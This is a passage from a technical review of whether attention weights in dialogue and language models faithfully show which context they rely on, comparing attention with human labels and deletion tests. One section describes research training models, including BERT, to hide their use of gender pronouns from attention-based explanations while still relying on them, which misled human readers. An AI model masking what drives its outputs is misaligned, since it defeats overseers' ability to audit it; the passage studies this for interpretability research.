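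Using the selected heads instead of Stella improved retrieval of the evidence much more than it improved the answers. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model answer each question from only the ten highest-ranked passages. When the selected heads ranked the passages, those ten contained 91.8% of the evidence and the model scored 60.2. When Stella ranked them, the ten contained 77.6% and the model scored 58.4.

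## Whether agreement shows that the model relies on the right evidence

Researchers who report that attention weights match human labels usually want to conclude something about the reply, namely that the model answered as it did because of the right utterances. That argument has four premises:

1. The model gives its largest attention weight to a certain utterance.
2. Annotators marked that utterance as relevant to the response.
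3. The utterance with the largest weight has the most influence on the model's reply.
4. The utterance that annotators marked is the one a good reply should draw on.

A correlation study measures how often the first two premises are true together. Premise 3 is the most likely to fail, and no comparison with labels can test it because it is a claim about the model's computation. Premise 4 is a reasonable convention that causes problems mainly when weights and labels disagree.

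### Why a large weight can have little influence

Suppose a model has to choose between a specific reply and a stock one, and its output layer decides by multiplying the mixture $c$ by a vector $w$. A positive result favours the specific reply. Because $c$ is a weighted sum of utterance vectors,

$$w \cdot c = \sum_j \alpha_j \,(w \cdot h_j) .$$

Each utterance's contribution is its attention weight times $w \cdot h_j$, which measures how strongly its vector favours one reply over the other. If three utterances have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and values of $w \cdot h_j$ of 0.1, −3 and −1, they contribute 0.07, −0.60 and −0.10. The sum is −0.63, so the model chooses the stock reply. The utterance with 70% of the weight contributes least, because its value of $w \cdot h_j$ is so close to zero. Norm-based scores might not reveal this, because they ignore the vectors' direction.

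The model can also use an utterance that has a small attention weight, because the encoder may already have mixed that utterance's content into the vectors of other utterances.

### Four combinations of agreement and reliance

A customer writes, "I ordered a blue kettle but you sent a red one." The agent apologizes and asks for the order number, and the customer answers "4471". Annotators mark only the complaint as relevant to the reference response, "We will send the blue kettle tomorrow." Four models could behave as follows:

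| | The reply depends on the complaint | The reply does not depend on the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest weight on the complaint** | The model promises a blue kettle. If the customer had ordered a green one, it would have promised a green one. | The model writes "Please wait a moment", whatever the customer ordered. |
| **Largest weight elsewhere** | The model puts most weight on "4471" but promises a blue kettle, because its encoder has carried the complaint into the vector for "4471". | The model puts most weight on the agent's apology and apologizes again. |

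In a correlation study, both models in the top row count as successes and both in the bottom row count as failures, so the study can't distinguish the model that uses the complaint from the one that ignores it.

Large language models can also behave differently with nearly the same attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word, which models sometimes violate. In the cases where most violations occurred, the model's average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when it used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 whether or not the model used the word. The paper describes attention weights as a "routing" signal, not a direct indicator of information use. But these figures are averages over all heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

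### Whether other weights would give the same prediction

If a prediction depends on the attention weights, changing them should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace tested this on recurrent networks that classified texts, answered questions or judged whether one sentence follows from another. They kept the rest of each trained model fixed and shuffled its attention weights 100 times per text. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering.

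"Attention is not Explanation" reports that, for many texts, replacing the model's attention weights with very different ones left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste" and the alternative ones emphasized "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both. Shuffling the weights typically changed that output by only 0.006. The clearest exception was recognizing diabetes from hospital records. When the model had predicted diabetes, changing the weights did alter its prediction, probably because a few words in the record were strong evidence.

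This can happen when a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence over the whole text, which makes $w \cdot h_j$ in the formula above similar at every position. With values of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, any set of weights gives a total between 1.9 and 2.1, or a probability between 0.87 and 0.89. If the values are 0, 0 and 6 instead, lowering the third weight from 0.6 to 0.1 reduces the probability from 0.97 to 0.65.

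Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had edited the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the edited weights. They also argued that the original weights can be one valid explanation even if other weights would have led to the same prediction.

Their own experiments used recurrent models that chose between two labels. They trained new models, called adversaries, to reproduce the original model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, so information could not spread between words. The table gives F1 scores for four of their datasets. The weight difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights, which is at most about 0.69.

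| | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Same design, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Weight difference, adversary and original | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| Simple network, original weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

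On film reviews, the adversarial model was as accurate as the original despite having very different attention weights. A reader could not recover the reasons for a prediction from the weights alone, because two models can make the same predictions with different attention weights. On the diabetes data, the adversarial model lost accuracy, so the original weights were harder to replace.

The simple network's results show that the original weights are not arbitrary. On three of the four datasets, it did much better with them than with the adversary's weights, so they tend to mark words that carry information about the label. But this isn't evidence that the original model uses those words, since an annotator's highlights might help the simple network just as much.

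A model can also benefit from attention without needing the particular weights it learned. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) predicted outcomes such as death within a year from hospital notes. Adding attention to a recurrent model raised its AUC on that task from 0.74 to 0.83. When they replaced the learned weights, at test time only, with weights from a separate word-counting model, AUC fell only to 0.80. The same replacement had a larger effect on another task, identifying 25 conditions, where attention had raised AUC from 0.78 to 0.86 and the replacement lowered it to 0.81. Because the replacement weights emphasized words that predict the outcome, these results are weaker evidence against the learned weights than similar results from shuffled weights would be.

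HRAN, too, predicts replies better with its utterance-level weights than without them, but a different set of weights might have done as well.

### Whether the largest weight marks the most influential item

Another test compares attention with direct measures of influence. Jain and Wallace correlated attention weights with gradient and leave-one-out scores within each text. For the recurrent models, the mean Kendall correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradient scores and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out scores, depending on the dataset and class. For a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradient scores was 0.48 to 0.84. This difference supports their suggestion that recurrent encoders weaken the correlation because they mix words together before attention is applied.

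A low correlation between attention and another measure may reflect a fault in the other measure. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarizes Neely and colleagues' objection that such comparisons assume the other measure is nearly ideal, even though many such measures agree poorly with one another. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, however, gradient and leave-one-out scores generally agreed considerably better with each other than with attention.

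Serrano and Smith (*Is Attention Interpretable?*, 2019) avoided this problem by removing items and observing how the output changed. Their models sorted product reviews, film reviews and questions into five or ten classes. Some of the models weighted the words in each sentence and then the sentences, much as HRAN weights words and then utterances. The documents averaged between 4 and 16 sentences, comparable in length to many dialogue contexts.

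"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested document classifiers by setting the largest sentence weight to zero and rescaling the others to add up to 1, then repeating this with a randomly chosen sentence. Removing the highest-weighted sentence usually changed the predicted probabilities more. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the predicted class. Even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two removals often had nearly the same effect on the probabilities.

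One reason is redundancy. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one at a time, in order of either attention or gradient, until the prediction changed. An order that puts the important items first should need fewer removals. For every model with an encoder that mixes neighbouring words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. For models without such an encoder, the attention order generally did as well or better.

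They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance. This describes their results fairly, and it means that premise 3 is often true but not safe to assume.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to different assumptions about what makes an explanation faithful. Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights relies on the assumption that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training relies more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Removal tests depend on each part of the input contributing independently. None of these assumptions is secure. For example, two models could both write "Please wait a moment", one because it recognized a complaint and the other because it gives that reply to every input.

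### Models that hide what they rely on

The strongest evidence against premise 3 comes from models built to violate it. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, added a penalty to the training loss for any attention to a chosen set of words:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big) ,$$

where $I$ is the set of words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when these words get no attention and grows without limit as they approach all of it.

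In one task, a model had to identify the gender of a biography's subject from pronouns. BERT, a pretrained Transformer, was 72.8% accurate with the pronouns hidden. With the pronouns visible and the penalty applied, it was 99.9% accurate while giving them less than 0.001% of its attention on average. It could not have been so accurate without using them.

A recurrent model got around the penalty even more simply, because its encoder passed information from the pronouns to neighbouring words. When Pruthi and colleagues set its attention to the pronouns to exactly zero after training, it still classified over 99% of biographies correctly. A model without such an encoder fell to about 50% accuracy in the same test. During training, it had stayed accurate because the pronouns' vectors grew longer, which offset their small weights.

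Pruthi and colleagues also tested models that generate text. The table shows their results for English–German translation. The aligned word is the English word that an automatic alignment tool matches to the German word the model is writing.

| Translation model | Attention on aligned words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.6% | 24.4 |
| Weak penalty | 7.0% | 23.7 |
| Strong penalty | 1.1% | 20.6 |
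| Equal weights | 5.9% | 18.5 |
| No attention | 0% | 14.9 |

With the weak penalty, the model gave aligned words little more than an equal share of its attention but translated almost as well as the ordinary model. Even with the strong penalty, it translated better than the model with equal weights.

To test whether manipulated attention weights mislead people, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students a model's predictions of whether someone was a physician or a surgeon, with words highlighted according to the model's attention. With ordinary weights, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated weights, they thought it had influenced none, although both models used gender and were about equally accurate. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, close to the 3.00 for the ordinary ones. The study had only three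 readers, but it shows that misleading weights can still convince people.

These experiments prove that attention weights can fail to reflect what a model relies on, but not that they usually do. Ordinary dialogue models are not trained with a penalty that rewards hiding what they rely on. Some, however, are trained with direct pressure on their attention weights. Shen and colleagues pulled the weights towards similarity scores, and Xing and Gulla penalized attention to inserted utterances. Such training could improve agreement by changing the weights without changing the evidence the model uses. This is less of a concern for Xing and Gulla, because using an irrelevant utterance does little to help a model, whereas Pruthi and colleagues' models needed the forbidden words to stay accurate.

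### What carries over to generated dialogue

Jain and Wallace, like Wiegreffe and Pinter, studied models that produce a single label or answer, and both pairs left text generation to future work. Chaszczewicz reports that Vashishth and colleagues argue that the critics, including Serrano and Smith, considered only one type of task and that attention explains more in others.

Critics of attention found that the weights were the least reliable guide to an input's influence when the encoder mixes information between inputs. This problem also applies to HRAN and ReCoSa, which mix information between utterances before computing their final weights. The weights would probably be a better guide in a dialogue model that encodes each utterance separately.

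Redundant evidence may be less common in dialogue than in film reviews. A review can express the same opinion in ten sentences, while a customer may give an order number only once. A reply that needs the number then depends on that one mention, much as the prediction depended on a few words in the diabetes records. Stock replies such as "Please wait a moment" are an exception, because almost any context supports them.

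The thresholds used in classification to decide whether a prediction has changed do not transfer to dialogue. Jain and Wallace counted a prediction as unchanged if the output probabilities moved by no more than 0.01. A reply of ten words is ten successive predictions, so a change of 0.01 in each could shift the probabilities of whole replies by almost 0.10. Serrano and Smith's criterion, a change in the top prediction, is too sensitive. They point out that almost anything might change the top prediction in a task such as translation. In dialogue, moving from "Please wait" to "Please hold on" would count as a change although the two replies mean the same thing.

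### Where the weights control what the model reads

Attention weights are part of the model's computation, though critics sometimes make them sound like a by-product. An utterance with a weight of exactly zero contributes nothing to the weighted sum. In some designs, the weights also determine which utterances later parts of the model receive, as with DialoGen's selection of earlier turns. Jain and Wallace themselves consider such "hard" selection promising, because only the selected text can then be responsible for the output.

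Hard selection gives better evidence of which utterances the reply generator didn't use than of which it did, because the generator may ignore an utterance it receives. Even information from an excluded utterance might reach the generator another way. In DialoGen, for example, the language model also receives a summary vector.

*Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Models Analysis And Evaluation Through Attention* (Dinarelli, Niaouri and colleagues, 2023) offers the most direct defence of attention in a task close to dialogue. It examines English–German models that read three earlier sentences along with the one they are translating. German pronouns depend on grammatical gender, so translating "it" may require knowing which noun it refers to, and that noun can be in an earlier sentence. Annotators had already marked the links between pronouns and nouns in the texts.

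Dinarelli and colleagues argue mainly that these models have access to the context only through attention. That is true, but it implies only that the context could not affect the translation if all the weights on it were zero, in every layer and head. A large weight in one layer doesn't necessarily show which word the model used. They averaged the heads of a single encoder layer, and earlier layers could already have moved the information to other positions. The argument also doesn't apply to some dialogue models. In Xing and Gulla's StaticUI, a recurrent network gives the decoder a second source of context.

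Two of their examples show how hard it is to infer reliance from a match. In one, "it" refers to malaria, the largest weight is on "malaria", and the model correctly writes the feminine pronoun "sie". This is fairly good evidence of reliance, because the usual translation without context would be the neuter "es". In the other, "it" refers to a parasite, but the largest weight is on "drug" and the model writes "es". Dinarelli and colleagues note that this agrees with the neuter German word for "drug", but the model would probably also have written "es" if it had ignored the context.

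Their comparison of two models makes the problem clearer. One model encodes the context separately and the other joins it to the current sentence.

| | Separate encoders | Joined text |
|---|---|---|
| Marked links that get the largest weight in their sentence | 45.9% | 10.5% |
| Overall translation quality (BLEU) | 32.17 | 32.08 |
| Accuracy on a pronoun test | 61.1% | 74.4% |

Judged by its attention, the model with separate encoders uses context far better, but the other model is 13 points more accurate on the pronoun test, which requires context. The comparison is imperfect because that model also reads its earlier German sentences. Even so, someone choosing between the two by attention would have picked the one that translates pronouns less accurately.

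Dinarelli and colleagues defend attention only as a plausible explanation, not a faithful one. They acknowledge that a model can attend to the right word and still mistranslate it, or translate a word correctly without attending to it.

### When weights and annotators disagree

A model's attention weights can match human labels poorly even when the model uses the right evidence. The model in the bottom left of the kettle table uses the complaint but puts its largest weight on the order number, so a reader who checked only the weights would wrongly call it faulty.

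The model may also use evidence that annotators overlooked. Suppose a customer opens a conversation in very formal language and later asks about a refund. If an annotator is asked which utterances are related to the response, they would mark the refund question. A model could reasonably also give weight to the opening, because it helps determine how formal the reply should be. Similarly, if a customer mentions an order number twice, the annotator may mark the first mention while the model uses the second.

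Disagreement can even be a sign that the weights are informative. Suppose a model answers the complaint about the kettle with "Hello, how can I help you?" and puts most of its attention weight on a greeting. The reply is bad and the weights match no sensible label, but they may accurately show why the model went wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for keeping human labels out of tests of faithfulness partly because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. A researcher who picks the attention head that agrees best with annotators may pick one that hides such mistakes.

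Jacovi and Goldberg say that an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who relies on one when assessing whether a defendant will reoffend. The stakes are lower in customer service, but a company could make the same kind of error if it saw large attention weights on its customers' complaints and concluded that its system relies on them.

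### What agreement can support

Agreement can serve as a screening test. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) suggests using attention weights to diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong parts of its input, if researchers know which parts are right. If a dialogue model's weights match human relevance labels no better than recency does, that is a reason to investigate further.

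A match between attention weights and human labels is stronger evidence that the model relies on the labelled utterance if matches are rare when it doesn't. Suppose 60% of a model's replies depend on the utterance that annotators marked. If the weights rank that utterance first in 70% of the replies that depend on it and 50% of those that don't, a match raises the probability of reliance from 60% to only 68%, and a mismatch lowers it to 47%. If the rates are 90% and 10%, a match raises the probability to 93%. Researchers can't get these rates from the labels, so they have to estimate them by changing the conversation and observing the reply, at least for a sample.

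The rates will probably differ between models and kinds of conversation. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to ask where an explanation is reliable enough to be useful. For example, attention might be a good guide when a reply has to repeat an order number but a poor one when the model offers sympathy.

Agreement can also be used to describe where a model places its attention weight, without assuming that the weight influences the response. For example, a study can report that a model gives relevant utterances more weight than irrelevant ones at the same distance from the response. This may help a designer who wants to reduce a bias towards recent turns.

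Comparisons between models are safest when the models share a design and researchers extract the scores the same way, because architectural differences can reverse the ranking, as in the translation study. Even then, retraining can change the weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained one design from different random starting points, the weights stayed similar for short sentences about films but varied considerably for records of patients without diabetes. A difference in agreement between two dialogue models means little if retraining either one could produce a difference as large.

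## Testing reliance by changing the conversation history

If a reply depends on an utterance, removing or changing that utterance should make the reply less likely. Researchers can test this without looking at attention weights. They run the model once with the original history and once with an altered one, then compare the probabilities it gives to the same reply.

### Measuring the effect of a deletion

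Let $y_1, \dots, y_m$ be the words of the response, $X$ the original context and $X'$ the altered one. The effect of the alteration is

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \big[ \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X') \big] .$$

If $X'$ is the context without one utterance, $\Delta$ is that utterance's leave-one-out score. The change in context multiplies the response's perplexity by $\exp(\Delta/m)$, a factor that can be compared across responses of different lengths.

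Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the words of "waiting for dispute resolution" in the dispute conversation:

| | Full context | Without the opening question | Without "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "waiting" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "for" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "dispute" | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| "resolution" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Whole response | 0.072 | 0.0009 | 0.065 |
| Perplexity | 1.93 | 5.77 | 1.98 |

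Deleting the opening question makes the response 80 times less likely, so $\Delta$ = log 80 = 4.38. The word "dispute" accounts for 3.22 of this. Deleting "yes" gives a $\Delta$ of only 0.11, so this model depends on the opening question and hardly at all on the post.

*AttriBoT* (2024) points out that scoring every part of a very long context in this way can take far more computation than generating the response. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) proposes estimating all the leave-one-out scores together and computing exact values only for those with the largest expected errors.

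### Early dialogue models

Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* They trained recurrent models, with and without attention, and a small Transformer on four dialogue datasets. They altered the histories in ten ways, only at test time, and measured how much the perplexity of the reference response increased. Five alterations affected whole utterances and five the words inside them. The table gives some of the results for DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations.

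| | Recurrent, no attention | Recurrent with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, unaltered history | 32.90 | 29.65 | 28.73 |
| First utterance deleted | +0.13 | +0.32 | +0.27 |
| Last utterance deleted | +5.08 | +4.84 | +2.43 |
| All but the last deleted | +1.70 | +4.76 | +3.28 |
| Utterances shuffled | +3.35 | +2.54 | +0.82 |
| Words shuffled in every utterance | +3.37 | +2.82 | +0.15 |
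| All nouns deleted | +1.06 | +2.22 | +2.60 |

For the recurrent model with attention, deleting the last utterance would make a typical ten-word response about 4.5 times less likely, while deleting the first would make it only 1.1 times less likely. If this model gave the first utterance a large attention weight, it would therefore be risky to conclude that the response depended on that utterance.

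However, the average could hide exceptions. If the first utterance mattered in only 5% of conversations, the same average would mean that deleting it made a ten-word response more than eight times less likely in those conversations. To find them, researchers would have to compare the effect of the deletion with the attention weight in each conversation.

Although deleting the first utterance had little effect, deleting all the utterances before the post raised perplexity almost as much as deleting the post itself, so the model did rely on some of the earlier conversation. The contrast is greater on MutualFriends, a dataset in which two speakers work out which friend they have in common. Deleting the first utterance raised the attention model's perplexity of 10.60 by 0.08, deleting the last raised it by 1.35, and deleting everything except the last raised it by 32.13.

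Deleting the nouns affected the Transformer, but shuffling the words of every utterance barely did. Sankar and colleagues suggest that the model treats the history much like an unordered collection of words. If so, a large attention weight on an early utterance would reflect the words it contains and depend little on how they fit together.

Sankar and colleagues assume that a model makes little use of information if destroying that information has little effect. They conclude that the models use far less of the history than is available. Another possible explanation is that many replies in everyday conversation don't depend on the opening turn, so even an ideal model would show a small effect. The numbers also don't carry over to current systems because the models were small. The Transformer had two layers with two attention heads each, and the recurrent models had two layers with vectors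 of length 128.

Shen and Lin (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Context Length for Open-Domain Dialog Generation*, found a similar limit in a small Transformer and in GPT-2, an early pretrained language model. Training with more than five utterances of context on DailyDialog, or more than nine on PersonaChat, a dataset of small talk, improved perplexity little or not at all.

Shen and Lin also looked for the context length that made each reference response most likely. Using that length instead of the maximum lowered perplexity on DailyDialog by 1.09 for the Transformer and 0.51 for GPT-2. These figures are too optimistic, because picking the best of several lengths after seeing the response can only lower perplexity, even if the differences are random. Still, deleting an utterance can make a response more likely, so leave-one-out scores can be negative. Researchers should keep the sign of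 these scores when comparing them with relevance labels.

### Large language models

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues came closest to repeating the "all but the last" test on recent models. They took real conversations between people and chat assistants and had four language models, including GPT-5.2, reply with different amounts of history. Another model, GPT-5, compared the replies. Replies were often about as good with only the latest exchange before the user's current turn as with the full history, but they were considerably worse with no history. A language model classified 36.4% of the users' turns as self-contained.

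These comparisons measure reply quality, which can stay the same even when the reply changes completely. They can also reveal harmful reliance. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for code that uses a method called UMAP and later writes "use t-SNE instead". When the history included its earlier code, the model copied a setting from it that didn't belong in the new code, which introduced a bug. Without that code, it answered correctly. An annotator would probably mark the earlier code as relevant, but relying on it made the model's reply worse.

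In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the user revealed the requirements of a task, such as a programming or maths problem, over several turns. They replaced a single earlier assistant turn with the word "Acknowledged", had the same model regenerate its later turns in response to the recorded user messages, and scored the final answer. They did this 1,440 times in 237 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Averaged over conversations, 57.6% of the replacements left the score unchanged, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it.

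The difference between the last two figures is not evidence that earlier turns do more harm than good, because Li and colleagues selected conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received all the requirements at once. In 157 of the 237 conversations, the model had originally scored zero on a pass-or-fail task, so a replacement could not lower the score. Where the score stayed the same, the reply may still have changed from one wrong answer to another.

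The distance between the replaced turn and the end of the conversation had almost no correlation with the effect of replacing it (Spearman's rho = −0.005). The last utterance had a strong effect in the older models, but the experiments aren't directly comparable because Sankar and colleagues deleted utterances by either speaker, including the one that the response answered, whereas Li and colleagues never altered the user's messages.

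There is less evidence on the order of turns. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) reports that reordering synthetic dialogues changed 8.5% to 18.5% of the answers from two Gemini models. The paper puts this result in an appendix because its tests of dialogue order used different scoring methods.

### Attention compared with deletion effects

In *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021) included attention among the explanation methods they compared. They scored individual words, using two pretrained models that they had trained further on DailyDialog. One version of their own method, LERG, averages the effect of adding word $x_i$ to random subsets $S$ of the other input words:

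$$\Phi_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_S \big[ \log p(y_j \mid S \cup \{x_i\}, y_{<j}) - \log p(y_j \mid S, y_{<j}) \big] .$$

This scores each pair of an input word and a response word. To compare the methods, they showed people only the top-scoring 20% of words in a message and asked them to pick the human reply from four candidates. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| How the words were chosen | Correct picks |
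|---|---|
| At random | 36.2% |
| Attention | 34.8% |
| Gradient | 42.5% |
| LIME (a linear model of removal effects) | 46.4% |
| LERG, the version above | 56.0% |

Words with high attention were no more useful than random ones. With 600 answers per method, the difference of 1.4 percentage points is well within sampling error. However, this test measures whether the words help people guess the reply. That is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because a model might rely on words that mean little to a reader.

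Tuan and colleagues also removed each method's top-ranked words and measured how much the perplexity of the human reply rose. LERG again did better than similar existing methods, although methods based on removing words have an advantage in this test.

To test AT2, their method of weighting attention heads to predict deletion effects, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random sets of sentences or words from a text and each time calculated the probability that the model would give its original response. They also added up the scores of the parts that remained after each removal, then computed the rank correlation between these sums and the probabilities. Unlike a comparison with single deletions, this tests the scores on combinations of deletions.

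AT2 predicted the effects about as well as methods that need many removals for every new response. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked almost as well as those learned from the task itself. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half as long as a single run of the model.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries, questions about texts and models' written reasoning, not on conversations. A useful test for dialogue would compare the heads that best predict the effects of deleting text with those that best match human relevance labels. If the two sets hardly overlap, choosing heads by their agreement with human labels would be a poor way to find what the model relies on.

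Li and colleagues compared attention with influence in actual conversations, using the model Qwen3-14B and three of their six task types. Attention did not distinguish turns whose replacement improved the final score from turns whose replacement left it unchanged. This is fairly direct evidence against treating attention as a measure of influence, but it comes from one model, and the main comparison leaves out turns whose replacement lowered the score. Attention heads selected by the method Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose might do better.

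### Unnatural conversations

Deleting an utterance can leave a conversation that makes no sense. If the agent's question about the order is deleted from the dispute conversation, the customer says "yes" without being asked a question. The response may then become less likely because the model has rarely seen such input, even if it did not use the question's content.

For this reason, a larger effect doesn't always mean that a model uses the history better. The model could instead be more fragile. *Which Kind Is Better in Open-domain Multi-turn Dialog, Hierarchical or Non-hierarchical Models?* (2020) interprets a larger drop in performance after such alterations as more effective use of context.

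Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, trained models to be sensitive to changes in the conversation history. They rewarded responses that became much less likely when they altered the history. This discourages stock replies, which stay about equally likely. After this training, altering the history raised perplexity on DailyDialog by 3.69 on average, compared with 2.71 before. The difference is only about one standard error over five runs. Even a clearer difference wouldn't prove that the model had learned to use the right utterances, because it was trained on the same kinds of alteration.

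Researchers can reduce the problem by replacing an utterance instead of deleting it. Li and colleagues' placeholder keeps the speakers alternating, but it also shortens the history. To test whether the length mattered, they replaced each earlier assistant turn in 264 conversations, once with a single "Acknowledged" and once with the word repeated to the original length. The average score rose by 0.069 and 0.068 respectively, so the shorter history does not explain the effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the text in place but prevent the model from attending to it.

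Another approach is to train a model on altered conversations so that it is familiar with them. *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) compared models trained on ordered and shuffled dialogues. On ordered DailyDialog conversations, their perplexities differed by less than two points on average. The paper calls this difference minor, but it could still include a real effect of order, since shuffling utterances at test time raised the perplexity of Sankar and colleagues' Transformer by only 0.82.

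The most natural alteration changes only the content in question, such as the colour of the kettle the customer ordered, so the conversation still makes sense. Someone has to write a suitable alternative for each utterance, which is harder for a greeting or an expression of sympathy than for a colour or an order number.

### Duplicates and restatements

When a customer gives an order number twice, both mentions can get a leave-one-out score of 0. For example, this happens if the reply's log-probability is −2 with either or both mentions and −6 with neither. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in groups of cooperating language models, where removing one agent has no effect if its clone can do the same work.

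The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids this by averaging an utterance's contribution over every sequence in which the utterances could be added to the context. In half of these sequences, a given mention of the order number comes before the other and raises the log-probability by 4. In the other half, it comes second and adds nothing. Each mention therefore gets a score of 2. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) also compares Shapley values with leave-one-out scores and gives a case in which duplicates make leave-one-out fail.

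Calculating exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the utterances, 32 for five utterances and 1,024 for ten. Many of these subsets are less natural than a conversation with one utterance deleted. Shapley values also give two identical mentions equal credit, even if the model uses only one when both are present. Deleting both mentions together is a simpler check if researchers know which utterances to group.

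Restatements are harder to detect than duplicates. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) studied conversations in which an assistant calls software tools and repeats or summarizes the results. In one conversation, an airline assistant promises that travel insurance will cover a refund. The assistant based the promise on a health reason the user gave and an insurance record it had looked up. A single round of attribution gave the highest score to a message that confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance.

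In customer-service conversations, two attention-based methods found an average of 18% of the original sources in a single round. When Tang and colleagues worked backwards, repeating the procedure for each assistant turn it had identified, they found 87%. Language models labelled the sources, and people checked only a sample. The test measures agreement with those labels rather than influence on the model. A leave-one-out test could miss the same sources, because deleting the original statement may have little effect if a later turn repeats it.

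Researchers who alter one turn in a conversation must decide whether to keep the later turns fixed or regenerate the assistant's side of them. If they keep the later turns fixed, they measure only the altered turn's direct effect on the reply. Regenerating the assistant's later turns, as Li and colleagues do, also includes effects that pass through those turns. Neither method captures how a real user would have reacted to a different assistant turn.

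### Which response to hold fixed

Sankar and colleagues measured the probability of the reference response, as did Tuan and colleagues. Tuan and colleagues argue that a generated reply is only one of many a model might produce, and that errors accumulate during generation. Using the reference response is reasonable for testing how well the model uses the history to predict what people say.

It is less useful for explaining the model's own behaviour. Suppose a model answers every complaint with "Please wait a moment". Deleting the complaint about the kettle might lower its probability of "We will send the blue kettle tomorrow" from one in a billion to one in a trillion. That is a large effect ($\Delta$ = 6.9), but the customer would get the same reply either way.

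Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the model's own reply fixed, but this creates a smaller bias. The model wrote that reply with the full context, so almost any change to the context will tend to make the reply less likely. A positive deletion effect is therefore weak evidence of reliance unless it exceeds the effect of deleting a comparable utterance.

Generating a new reply after each deletion shows directly what the user would see, but replies can vary even when the history stays the same. Li and colleagues reran 60 of their replacements twice, with the models' random sampling switched off. The score moved in the same direction, or stayed the same, across all three runs in only 43 of the 60. Studies that regenerate replies should also rerun the unaltered conversation to measure how much replies vary without any deletion.

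### Comparing labels, attention and deletion effects

A combined test gives every utterance three scores for the same response: a human relevance label, an attention weight and a deletion effect. Researchers then report the correlation between each pair of scores. The model should generate the response itself, and annotators should label the utterances for that response without seeing the other scores.

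All three correlations are necessary because two of them don't determine the third. If labels have a correlation of $r_1$ with attention and $r_2$ with deletion effects, the correlation between attention and deletion effects can be as low as

$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)} .$$

With $r_1 = r_2 = 0.6$, this is −0.28, so attention and deletion effects can both agree moderately well with human judgments and still disagree with each other.

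The following conversation and its numbers are invented. A customer contacts an internet provider, and the model replies "Please restart your router." Annotators mark the two utterances that describe the fault.

| Utterance | Label | Attention weight | Deletion effect ($\Delta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer reports that the connection drops every evening | 1 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| 2. Agent thanks the customer for contacting internet support | 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
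| 3. Customer adds that it began after moving the router | 1 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 4. Agent asks the customer to wait | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 5. Customer asks if anyone is there | 0 | 0.20 | 1.6 |

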